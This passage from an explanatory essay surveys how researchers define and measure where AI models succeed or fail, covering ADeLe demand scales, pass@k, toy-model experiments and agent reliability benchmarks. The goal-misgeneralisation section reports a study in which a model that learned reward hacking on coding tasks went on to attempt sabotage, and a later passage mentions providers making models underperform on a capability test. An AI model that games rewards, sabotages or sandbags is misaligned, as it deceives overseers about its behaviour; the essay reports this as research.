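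*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) reports higher scores on an easier test. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, decoded 98.4% of words across all 25 shifts, against 44% for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has no reasoning training. Neither model is current. The test used single seven-letter words chosen from the most probable ones, so the scores don't show whether improbable sentences still cause trouble.

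Step-by-step reasoning may help because it breaks an unfamiliar task into familiar pieces. For example, text encoded by shifting each letter 12 places is rare, but a model can decode it by counting back through the alphabet, which is a common procedure. If this explanation is right, the steps have to be familiar, and one can't tell from the request what they are.

### Theorems that no training text contained

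The mathematics of 2026 is the clearest evidence that models can succeed on novel problems. In February, a challenge called First Proof set ten research questions that mathematicians had picked because they were unlikely to be in the training data. Models solved more than half of them, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how, in May, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody had found a proof before, so the training data can't have contained one. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of code for the proof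 checker Lean and that independent mathematicians verified the steps with several checkers.

OpenAI's October release is more informative about the boundary because we know how many problems the model didn't solve. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports 372 results from about 4,000 open problems, and 63% of those results were full solutions. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so most needed a general argument. None of the 4,000 problems had a published solution, so they were all equally new in that sense. The model made progress on only about 9% of them, so something other than the newness of the answer must explain which ones.

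One can defend the distributional definition by pointing to the ingredients of a proof. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick, and two papers that used it, in the solutions to two very different problems. The trick was already in the literature, although its use on those problems was new. Perhaps every step of every such proof resembles something in the training data.

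That may well be true, but defending the definition this way makes it useless for prediction. Mathematicians could see that the trick was familiar once they had the proof, but beforehand they had no way to tell whether the solution would consist of familiar steps.

### A model that fails on the easiest puzzles

Similarity to the training data is a much better guide when those data are narrow and fully known. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model from scratch on only the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia generated a million random starting boards and solved each one with a conventional algorithm. Each training example was a string of symbols listing the starting board, the tiles to move, and a full stop to mark the solution. The model learned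 to predict the next symbol.

On 3,000 new boards, the model gave the algorithm's exact solution 2,996 times, solved two more by another route and failed twice. It can't have memorised the answers, since there are more than ten trillion possible boards. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from completion, it made a few needless moves and then tried to move a blocked tile. It did the same with a board that was already solved.

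Random boards are nearly always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards would probably include none. The model was reliable on the boards it had practised on but unreliable on boards close to the solution, which people find easier. For this model, the distribution of inputs is a much better predictor of success than human difficulty.

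Even here, whether an input is "like the training data" depends on what is compared. Every complete solution passes through a board one move from the end, so the model had finished that position correctly in 2,998 of the 3,000 tests. It had probably never been given the same position as a starting board, but a comparison of tile arrangements alone would have classed the input as familiar.

The model also gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%. A detector that relied on the model's own uncertainty would have missed both boards, but one that compared starting boards with the training set would have flagged them. The experiment shows how such a gap can arise but not how common such gaps are, because it used a toy model with a single skill, and large models see far more varied data.

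### Groups found inside the model

If topics and wording are poor guides to which inputs a model treats as similar, its internal activity might be a better one. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026; first published in December 2025) groups test items by this activity, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity down into thousands of separate features. Ideally each feature responds to one concept, such as football or legal language. An automated procedure labels each feature in words.

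The method runs a benchmark, marks the answers and records how strongly each item activates each concept. The model's score on concept c is then a weighted average:

score(c) = Σ m(i) · s(c, i) / Σ s(c, i)

where m(i) is 1 if the model gets item i right and 0 if it doesn't, and s(c, i) is the strength of the concept in that item. If one item activates "legal language" at 0.8 and the model gets it wrong, and another activates it at 0.2 and the model gets it right, the score is 0.2. Nobody has to decide in advance which groups to look for. Applied to small open models, the method picked up known weaknesses, such as a tendency to flatter users, as well as new ones.

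A suite of ten benchmarks did not cover 314 of the concepts found in Llama 3.1 8B at all. These were about 1% of the total and included some related to law. A good average score on that suite is therefore no evidence about how well the model handles requests that depend on those concepts.

A user could recognise some of these groups but not others. One of the best-covered concepts is labelled "English Premier League football discussions, especially about Manchester teams". Another is labelled "New conversation or topic segment boundary marker", which doesn't describe any kind of request. The researchers had a language model judge which of the Llama concepts were relevant to each benchmark, and the share judged relevant ranged from 4.9% to 34.5%.

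Even recognisable labels wouldn't be enough. A single request activates many concepts with different scores, so the reference class problem remains, with more than 45,000 classes to choose from. The user would also need access to the model's internals to see which concepts were active. And a low score doesn't show that the concept caused the errors, because the concept may occur most often in hard questions. The groups are more useful to a developer, who can look up the weak concepts and write new tests for them. Ordinary topics are easier for users to apply, and they can still reveal large differences in performance. Bohacek and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of a mathematics benchmark on which the overall score was 54% and scores by topic ranged from 27% to 74%.

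### Skill without the intended goal

Bhatia's model failed on unfamiliar boards because its skill didn't extend to them. A system can also keep its skill on unfamiliar inputs and use it for something its developers didn't intend. AI safety researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

In the standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. The agent earned its reward by getting the coin, which was always at the far right of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin in other places, the agent still dodged the monsters and cleared the obstacles, but it often ran past the coin to the right-hand end.

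During training, "get the coin" and "go to the far right" earned the same reward, so the training levels favoured neither goal. The divergence term in Ben-David's bound measures this kind of risk for classifiers, since it is large when two rules agree on the old inputs and disagree on the new ones. The researchers could reduce the problem by moving the coin in a small share of the training levels.

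Whether the new levels lie inside the agent's competence boundary depends on what counts as success. They lie outside it if success means getting the coin, but a tester who scored only survival and distance covered would put them inside. Failures of skill tend to be easier to notice, because an illegal move or a fall into a pit looks like a mistake, while an agent that runs expertly to the wrong place can look competent until someone checks what it was supposed to do.

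More recently, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained a large language model on real coding tasks that it could pass by cheating (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, 2025). The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, including attempts at sabotage. After standard safety training with chat-like prompts, it behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

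The safety training worked on inputs like its examples but didn't carry over to agentic work, where the model's coding skill was intact. A conversational test would have accurately measured how the model behaved in conversation but would have been misleading about agentic work, where it could do more damage. Because the researchers deliberately gave the model information about ways to cheat, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces the same difference in behavior.

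## Defining the boundary by capabilities

Other researchers define the boundary by comparing each request with the model's capabilities. A request lies inside if the model has enough of every capability that the request demands:

B(M, C) = { x : aⱼ ≥ dⱼ(x) for every capability j }

Here aⱼ is model M's level of capability j under conditions C, and dⱼ(x) is the level that request x requires.

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, use the high jump as an analogy. Knowing that an athlete succeeds on 85% of attempts is of little use unless we also know how high the bars were. If we know that the athlete can clear two metres, we can predict failure at three metres even if nobody has ever set the bar there. Similarly, a capability definition could cover requests that no benchmark contains, provided that someone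 can measure both the model's capabilities and the demands of the request.

### What it means to have a capability

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt an idea from the philosophy of human abilities. Roughly, a model has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they take no position on whether models are agents.

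The word "reliably" excludes lucky guesses. The condition about trying separates a lack of capability from other causes of failure. For example, Zhou and colleagues noticed that two early models, Babbage-002 and Davinci-002, often repeated the question instead of answering it. OpenAI had not trained either model to follow instructions, so their wrong answers to sums are weak evidence that they couldn't add.

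In 1968, the philosopher Keith Lehrer described a well-known hard case for analyses of this kind. Someone with a pathological aversion to red sweets is offered a bowl of them. They would succeed in taking one if they chose to, but the aversion prevents them from choosing to, so it seems wrong to say that they can. A model that always declines questions about medicines is similar. It might give the right dose every time if it answered. Under the conditional analysis, it would then have the capability, even though the request lies outside the boundary for a parent who needs a dose tonight.

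The analysis could also become impossible to test. If we can attribute every failure to the model not trying, no result could show that the model lacks a capability. A tester needs some independent sign that the model tried, such as an answer that addresses the question and shows its working.

Harding and Sharadin are concerned with general abilities, such as being able to hit a home run, and not with being able to hit one on the next pitch. A competence boundary has to cover particular cases, like the next pitch. To judge from a general ability whether a model can handle a particular case, we need to know how difficult that case is.

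The test must also fit the ability. In one of their examples, Kevin claims to be able to tell genuine Ming vases from forgeries. Testing Kevin on Yuan vases is useful only if they are similar enough to Ming vases. They also have to decide what counts as the model, and they choose the core function that turns a list of tokens into scores for the next token. They treat everything around it, including the method of picking a token from those scores, as background conditions, which belong to C in the formula above. They admit that this choice is largely a convention.

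### Measuring the model and the bar

The most developed attempt to measure both sides is ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", which Zhou and colleagues published as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature* in 2026. It works as follows:

1. The researchers wrote 18 scales of demand. Eleven concern cognitive capabilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling other people's minds, and five concern areas of knowledge. The last two are atypicality (how unlikely it is that the question has appeared before) and volume (the logarithm of the time a competent person would need). Each scale runs from 0, meaning no demand, to 5+, with three example questions for each level.
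2. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, which makes 289,944 ratings. Five people rated a sample and then settled on a consensus. The rank correlation between their consensus and GPT-4o's ratings ranged from 0.75 to 0.94, depending on the scale. A program added a score for how hard each answer is to guess, based on the number of options, as the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0* explains.
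3. The model being tested answers all the questions, and another program marks them.
4. For each scale, the researchers group the questions by level. They leave out any question that has a higher demand on another scale, so that a hard sum doesn't count as a failure of reading.
5. They fit an S-shaped curve of success against demand. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

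Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences and got 62% of the 3,785 relevant questions right. If someone added 500 copies of each of the 699 hardest questions, this score would drop below 40% because a larger share of the questions would be hard. The ability would still be 4.3, since the model's success rate at each difficulty level wouldn't change.

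The scales also cover much of the two previous definitions. Volume measures task length, like the time METR uses for its horizons, and atypicality roughly measures how unfamiliar a request is. In ADeLe, each is only one of 18 reasons a model might fail.

Researchers can use the same ratings to check what a benchmark tests. One set of questions from the Chinese civil service examination is supposed to measure logical reasoning, but Zhou and colleagues found that it also makes considerable demands on nearly every other scale. Tests with the same label can also differ greatly in difficulty. According to *ADeLe*, Microsoft's summary of the research, the same model can score above 90% on an undemanding test of "reasoning" and below 15% on a demanding one. People who disagree about whether models can reason may be relying on tests of different difficulty.

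### Combining the comparisons

Zhou and colleagues illustrate prediction with a system whose four abilities are at levels (1, 2, 4, 2) and a request whose demands are at levels (0, 4, 1, 0).

| Capability | Ability | Demand | Enough? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Second | 2 | 4 | No |
| Third | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| Fourth | 2 | 0 | Yes |

The system should fail, because its second ability is two levels below what the request demands. Its average ability (2.25) is well above the average demand (1.25), so an overall score would have wrongly predicted success. Comparing each ability with its demand also shows that success would require either more of the second ability or a request that demands less of it.

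An ability is only a 50% point, however, so "enough" and "not enough" are really probabilities. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues convert each gap between ability and demand into a probability with the standard logistic function:

σ(a − d) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

This gives 73%, 12%, 95% and 88% for the four gaps of 1, −2, 3 and 2. We still need a rule for combining the percentages, and the verdict depends on which rule we choose.

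| Rule | Predicted chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| Multiply all four | 7% |
| Take the lowest | 12% |
| Geometric mean | 52% |
| Generalised mean with exponent 0.25 | 57% |
| Ordinary average | 67% |

The supplement tests the last three rules on real results, using all 18 scales and the guessing score. The rule with exponent 0.25 best separated successes from failures. In the four-ability example, however, it gives a probability of success slightly above 50%, while the paper's own verdict is failure.

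Choosing a rule means taking a position on whether one capability can make up for another. Sometimes it can, as when we recognise a friend by face on a video call with poor sound. But legal reasoning, however strong, won't help someone translate a contract from a language they can't read. The definition at the start of this section assumes that one capability never makes up for another, which is simple but probably too strict.

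### How well it predicts

Zhou and colleagues therefore trained a statistical model, called an assessor, to predict from a question's demand levels whether a given AI model would get it right. They built one assessor for each of 15 models, the strongest of which was OpenAI's o1, from 2024.

They measured discrimination with the AUROC, which is the probability that the assessor gave a higher chance of success to a random question the model got right than to a random question it got wrong, with ties counted as half. A perfect assessor scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The table gives the preprint's averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

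| What the assessor uses | Familiar material | New tasks | New benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demand levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The question's text, read by a fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Similarity of wording | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The assessor based on wording did slightly worse than chance on new benchmarks. Its AUROC for GPT-4o was only 0.40, so the verbal clues it had learned were misleading. The assessor based on demand levels did much better. Its predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by an average of about 1 percentage point on familiar material and 4 on new benchmarks. The fine-tuned language model was off by 12 points on new benchmarks. Training it took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each AI model, while training the demand-level assessor took four seconds on a laptop chip.

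These good results support the claim that general demands carry over to new material better than wording does. They give less support to the idea that the capabilities cause the successes. An assessor that used only atypicality, volume and guessability, without the scales for cognition or knowledge, reached 0.74 on familiar material and 0.64 on new benchmarks. One that used every feature except those three reached 0.83 and 0.73. The two sets of features evidently overlap a good deal, perhaps because questions that need more reasoning also tend to take longer and to be rarer.

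Zhou and colleagues also tried two existing classifications of tasks, including Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to rank questions from recall up to evaluation. The choice of scales affected the results. With the simple formulas, the best average AUROC was 0.76 for ADeLe, 0.70 for Bloom's taxonomy and 0.67 for the other classification.

Microsoft puts the accuracy of the predictions at about 88% for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That figure needs a baseline. GPT-4o got 71% of the questions right, so someone who always predicted success would have been right 71% of the time. For o1 the same lazy forecast would have been right 84% of the time. (In *Nature*, GPT-4o's AUROC is 0.881, but an AUROC is not a share of correct predictions.)

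On new benchmarks, prediction was weaker for models trained to reason step by step, with an AUROC of 0.71 for o1 and 0.73 for o1-mini, compared with 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.82 for Llama 3.1 405B. On familiar material, o1 was nearly as predictable as GPT-4o (0.85 against 0.88). This counts against one possible explanation, that reasoning models usually run on settings that make their output more random, because randomness should have hurt prediction on familiar material too.

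Zhou and colleagues blame the questions instead. The battery has very few extremely hard questions, and the best models succeeded well above 0% of the time even at level 5. An assessor can't learn where a model fails from questions it mostly answers correctly. The benchmarks also cover different combinations of demands, so a new one may contain combinations missing from the assessor's training data. This seems the better explanation, but it casts doubt on the method's main promise, which was to predict success on untested combinations.

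### A legal test in four capabilities

Burden and colleagues, whose external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre is not the Commission's position, turn the AI Act's phrase "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" into a procedure built on ADeLe. They read "tasks" as cognitive domains. From a list of 14 they pick the four they consider most relevant:

- attention and search
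- comprehension and expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

They leave out other capabilities, such as physical interaction, because a model can be general without them. They accept that someone else could defend a different selection.

For each domain, the evaluator finds the demand level at which the model succeeds half the time. Burden and colleagues suggest defining the levels so that about one person in 10ˡ can answer a question of level l, or one in 1,000 at level 3. The evaluator then either averages the four results and compares the average with a threshold, or counts how many domains pass.

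The choice of average can determine whether a model with uneven scores counts as general-purpose. Suppose a model scores 5 in three domains and 1 in the fourth. Its arithmetic mean is 4.0. Its geometric mean, the fourth root of the product, is 3.3. Its harmonic mean, which is 4 divided by the sum of 1/5, 1/5, 1/5 and 1/1, is 2.5. At a threshold of 3.5, the model is general-purpose by the arithmetic mean but not by the other two.

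The 15 models from the ADeLe study were much more even than this, so the method of averaging hardly mattered. The threshold mattered a great deal:

| Threshold | Models that pass, out of 15 |
| --- | --- |
| 3.0 | 8 |
| 3.5 | 8 |
| 4.0 | 4 |
| 4.5 | 1 |

These counts are the same for all three means. At thresholds between the round numbers, the choice of mean can still change whether a borderline model passes. For example, at a threshold of 4.1, a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters passes on its arithmetic mean (4.13) but fails on its harmonic mean (4.09).

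Burden and colleagues say that a threshold of 4.0 seems to match what people intuitively regard as general-purpose, and give GPT-4o as an example of a model that qualifies. But GPT-4o averages 3.90 in their table, which falls below the threshold. The small DeepSeek model would pass, although few people would call it the more general of the two. The likely reason is that the four domains don't include knowledge. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge scores depend mostly on a model's size, while step-by-step reasoning raises scores for logic and abstraction. A test that leaves out knowledge therefore favours small models that reason step by step.

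The procedure also conflicts with the Act's rule of thumb that a billion parameters and large-scale training are enough to make a model general-purpose. Llama 3.2 1B meets that rule but averages 1.61, far below any threshold in the study. GPT-3.5 Turbo, at 2.30, would fail too, although people used it for a wide range of tasks in 2023.

If a provider could avoid legal duties by failing the test, it would have a reason to make its model do badly. Burden and colleagues recommend protocols to prevent this, and regular reviews of any threshold as models improve. A regulator can accept an arbitrary threshold if it applies the same one to everyone. But a user would learn very little from a pass about how the model would handle any particular request, since even the strictest version only requires the model to get half of the questions right at some level in each domain.

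### Human scales

Zhou and colleagues start from more than a century of psychologists' work on classifying human abilities and drop the parts that seem not to fit AI systems. They leave out working memory, for example, because they consider it not very informative about these systems. Prunty and colleagues, a team that shares several members with Zhou's, included working memory in the 18 new scales they wrote for the workplace. Neither choice is obviously wrong, but a model would get a different profile from each list, and possibly a different boundary.

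In *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) object to flat lists. Their taxonomy has 14 domains and 91 subskills in three layers. Perception, attention and memory form the lowest layer. Language, reasoning, emotion and theory of mind (working out what others believe and want) come next, and the top layer includes planning, creativity and moral reasoning. They place a capability higher if humans develop it later or if it builds on others. Moral reasoning, for instance, depends on theory of mind because judging whether an action was wrong often requires knowing what the person intended.

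Fang and colleagues begin from a kind of jaggedness they call "ability inversion", in which a model does well on advanced tasks but is unreliable on basic ones. This is a reason to doubt that a model's abilities build on each other in the same order as a human's. If they did, a tester could learn a lot from the lowest layer, because weak attention would rule out reliable planning. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't independently validated the proposed dependencies and offer the layers as hypotheses to test.

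Their survey does show which capabilities researchers have neglected. They sorted 15,934 papers on language models by the capabilities studied. Language meaning and reasoning each appeared in more than a fifth of the papers, but six of the 14 domains appeared in fewer than 2%. ADeLe has the same gap because it draws on existing benchmarks. It contains only about 300 questions in which modelling other minds is the dominant demand.

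The human meaning of the levels is also questionable. According to the *Nature* supplement, a level l means that a random group of 10ˡ people would have more than a 95% chance of including someone who gets the answer right. At level 4, this means about three people in 10,000 would get it right. Yet the preprint illustrates a level 4 demand on mind modelling with the Sally-Anne test, in which a child has to realise that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, not where Anne has since moved it. Most children can do this by about the age of five.

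This was only an illustration, and Burden and colleagues propose checking the scales against real people. A few dozen answers to each question would be enough for the lower levels, but confirming that one person in 100,000 can answer a question would require testing about 100,000 people. They suggest extrapolating from easier questions or recruiting experts, so the top of the scale would depend on a statistical model or a special group of people.

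Prunty and colleagues point out that interviews and exams concentrate on what distinguishes one person from another, so they leave out basic abilities that an AI system may lack, such as keeping a short instruction in mind. Published psychological tests are also small and likely to be in the training data, so a model may recognise the Sally-Anne test without being able to work out what a real colleague believes. Large benchmarks annotated with demand levels are partly meant to avoid this.

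Using a language model, GPT-4o, to annotate the questions looks circular. Prunty and colleagues reply that it only applies a rubric that human experts wrote, and that its ratings agree well with the experts' ratings. This answers part of the worry, but agreement shows only that GPT-4o and people rate the same features of a question as demanding. The evidence that those features make a question hard for a model is the quality of the predictions. The scales can't explain why a model answers one phrasing of a question correctly and another wrongly, because both phrasings will normally get the same ratings.

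### When half is not enough

An ability marks the level at which a model fails half the time. Few people would rely on a translator or a pharmacist with that record. As with METR's time horizons, the boundary for a higher success threshold t depends on the slope s of the curve as well as on the ability a:

d = a − ln(t / (1 − t)) / s

Take two imaginary models, both with an ability of 4.3, and suppose that one has a flat curve and the other a steep one.

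| Success threshold | Highest demand level, flat curve (s = 1) | Highest demand level, steep curve (s = 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 80% | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| 99% | None | 2.0 |

The two models have the same ability score, but only one of them ever reaches 99%. Slopes also differ in real data. Zhou and colleagues found steep curves for attention and flat ones for knowledge of the social sciences, where the demand level is a poor guide to success. A provider that published only a profile of abilities would leave out the slopes, which a cautious user most needs to know. The assessor doesn't solve the problem at high thresholds either, because its average error of 4 percentage points on new benchmarks is larger than the difference between 96% and 99%.

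The abilities themselves depend partly on the test questions. Step 4 removes questions that have a higher demand on another scale but keeps those where the demand is equal. If most of the hard science questions also demand hard reasoning, some reasoning failures will lower the science score. According to the supplement, the curves depend on such correlations.

### The top of the scale

The original battery is probably too easy for the strongest models of late 2026. In the Joint Research Centre study, o1 already averaged 5.33 across the four domains, on a scale whose top category is "5+". That figure is an extrapolation. Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point at level 20, where they assume that success is zero, so that every curve eventually comes down.

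Suppose a newer model gets 95% of the questions right at every level from 1 to 5. Curves that cross 50% at level 8 and at level 15 would fit these results almost equally well. The model's estimated ability would then depend more on the artificial point and the fitting method than on the model's answers. The approach is still useful because a scale with no upper limit can take harder questions without changing the old scores, while a percentage can't rise above 100. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric that would divide the current top category into levels from 5 to 10+. They would then need questions at those levels and people who can confirm the answers.

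In August 2026, Prunty and colleagues profiled six AI systems and found larger differences between cognitive dimensions than between model families. Their scales could therefore show that a system was stronger on one dimension than another, but they were less useful for telling the systems apart.

Their project also shows how hard the definition is to apply to ordinary work. Ideally, they would have rated real work requests on the same scales as the benchmark questions, but they judged this rarely feasible because employees don't have time to rate every request and most jobs have no collection of examples for a program to rate. Instead, they asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how important each capability was for their work, then weighted each system's abilities by importance.

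The resulting score measures how well a system's strengths match the job, but not whether the system is capable enough to do it. A one-line reminder and a forty-page legal appeal may both depend mainly on written expression, so a system could get the same score for both, although far more systems can write the reminder. Prunty and colleagues recommend using the scores to choose what to pilot, much as an employer might use an aptitude test to shortlist applicants but still require a probationary period.

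### Within reach in many attempts

A rival measure counts a problem as within a model's reach if any of k attempts succeeds. Researchers call the success rate on this basis pass@k. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts and a 92% chance in 256.

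Pass@k is an attractive measure of what a model could do because it counts capabilities that rarely show up in a single attempt. It became central to a dispute about reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers reward a model for attempts that reach the right answer. In April 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the original models overtook them as k grew. The researchers concluded that the training had made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but had somewhat narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

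To see how this can happen, suppose a model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time before training. After training, it always solves eight of them and never solves the other two. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 5% to 80%. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve all ten, while the trained model would still solve only eight.

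Others replied that a correct answer may be a lucky guess. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, as in some mathematics contests, 256 random guesses have a 23% chance of including it. In June 2025, Xumeng Wen and colleagues proposed counting an attempt as correct only if its reasoning was also sound. They used a language model to check the reasoning. By this measure, the trained model they tested kept its lead on contest problems even at large k.

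In May 2025, a team at Nvidia reported in *ProRL* that a small model trained for much longer, and on more varied problems, solved some kinds of puzzle on which the original model had failed in every attempt. The range of problems it could solve grew most where the original model had been weakest. Both findings may therefore be right, since they concern different amounts of training and different problems.

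No finite number of failed attempts can show that a model had no chance of finding a solution. If a model fails 256 times in a row, we can be 95% confident only that its chance of success is below about 1.2% per attempt. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or direct adjustment of a model's internal activity can bring out, from absent ones, which require training. It counts a capability as present only if average performance stays well above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. One success in 256 attempts would not meet that standard, so part of the dispute is about what to call a rare success. The theorems of 2026 don't settle the rest, because they show what trained models can achieve but not which part of the training made it possible.

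Pass@k fits the original schema as a boundary with a very low success threshold. A problem has an even chance of being solved in 256 attempts if each attempt succeeds 0.27% of the time. Whether such a threshold makes sense depends on what happens to the failed attempts. A mathematician with a proof checker can discard 255 bad proofs with little effort, and an attacker who is free to keep guessing may need only one attempt to work. But a parent who asks how much medicine to give and receives 256 different answers, one of them correct, still doesn't know the right dose.

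## How prompts, tools and users move the boundary

The definitions so far hold the conditions C fixed, but in practice these conditions vary from user to user. A change of wording, tools or user can move a request across the boundary while the model stays the same. We therefore have to ask whether the boundary belongs to the model alone, the model with its tools, or the model with its user.

### Seat, shape and situation

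In *Judgment and Agency* (2015), the philosopher Ernest Sosa divides a complete competence into a seat, a shape and a situation. The seat is the lasting skill, the shape is the person's present condition, and the situation is their surroundings. A good driver still has the skill while asleep, but is in poor shape when drunk and in a poor situation on an icy road. Only someone with all three is fully able to drive well at that moment.

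A language model's seat is most naturally its parameters, which stay the same from one request to the next. Its shape includes its settings, the computation it may use before answering, and the text already in the conversation. Its situation includes the harness, the tools, the request and the user. In the schema for a competence boundary, M is the seat, and C covers the shape and the situation.

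The division between condition and surroundings is less clear for a model than for a driver. A long conversation comes partly from the user, so it belongs to the surroundings, but it also affects everything the model does next, much as tiredness affects a driver. *AI's Reliability Gap*, in the newsletter arachnemag, cites a 2026 test on which Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96% of tasks with 8,000 tokens of material in front of it and 14.7% with 256,000. Reporting how much material the model was given matters more than deciding whether to count it as condition or surroundings.

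### Wording and format

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents cope with small changes. It tests 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the study uses 26 of its airline tasks. Earlier researchers had checked these tasks for errors.

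GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task. In separate tests, the researchers made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%, or changed formats, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". The score for each kind of change is

R = min(accuracy after the change / accuracy before it, 1)

An agent that falls from 80% to 68% scores 0.85. These are the results for the 15 agents in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages the two benchmarks:

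| What changed | Average score | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tools failed at random | 0.97 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Formats and field names | 0.95 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Wording of the request | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.96 |

Surprisingly, paraphrasing the request did more harm than breaking the tools. Some of the loss in every row may be noise, because the score falls when accuracy drops by chance but can't go above 1 when accuracy rises by chance. But the cap applies to all three rows, so it can't easily explain why paraphrasing stands out.

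The effect of paraphrasing also depends on the task. GPT-5.5 scored a perfect 1.000 for paraphrases on the airline tasks, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Its average over both benchmarks implies about 0.90 on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a slight misreading does little damage on the airline tasks because the agent has few possible actions, while on GAIA it can lead the agent to start a different web search.

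Rewording prompts can move the boundary without changing a model's accuracy. If paraphrases make the model fail three tasks it had passed and pass three it had failed, its accuracy stays the same, but the boundary has moved for six tasks.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

People often leave something important out of a prompt and add it later. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how this affects 15 models of the time. They took 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into separate facts. One instruction was a maths problem about a boy who makes 20 snowballs an hour, while two melt every 15 minutes, and who wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will take until he is ready, then gives the other facts one message at a time.

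GPT-4o-mini played the user. The researchers ran every instruction ten times for each model and format, which came to more than 200,000 conversations. To check that splitting had not lost any information, they also gave the models all the pieces at once, as a bulleted list. These are some of the scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the test:

| Task | Original instruction | All the pieces in one list | One piece at a time |
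| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing code | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Querying a database | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Calling software functions | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Solving word problems | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |

Across all models and tasks, giving the pieces of an instruction together in a list preserved 95% of the original performance, while giving them one at a time lowered it by 39%. In a smaller test with two models, even splitting an instruction into two pieces caused problems.

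Laban and Hayashi define a model's aptitude on each instruction as the 90th percentile of its ten scores, and its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, so the models could still do much of the work on a good run. But unreliability more than doubled, to about 50 points, and on bad runs the models tended to answer too early, guess missing facts, and build on their own mistakes.

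In a further experiment, GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6 when a final message repeated every fact. It scored 90.9 when given the same facts in a list with no earlier conversation. In Sosa's terms, the earlier conversation had left the model in poor shape, and a user would have done better to start a new one.

The simulated user revealed at most one fact per message, a stricter limit than in most real conversations. But it always supplied every fact eventually, which real users may not do.

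Later models still have this problem. arachnemag describes a 2026 benchmark, Human-in-Loop-Bench, that withholds necessary information and tests whether an agent asks for it. When the benchmark came out, models solved 75–89% of tasks within three attempts if they had all the information, but only 4–24% if they had to notice that some was missing. GPT-5.5 later reached about 29% when information was missing.

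### The same task again

Sometimes the result changes although nobody has altered anything. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times and gave it a consistency score of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. They set the temperature, which controls deliberate randomness in a model's output, to zero wherever they could. Results can still vary because, for example, the load on a server affects how its processors round numbers.

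GPT-5.5 scored 0.83 for consistency of outcome on the airline tasks and about 0.59 on GAIA, the second figure being inferred from its average over both benchmarks. Its accuracy was 79.5% on the airline tasks and 62.8% on GAIA, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model.

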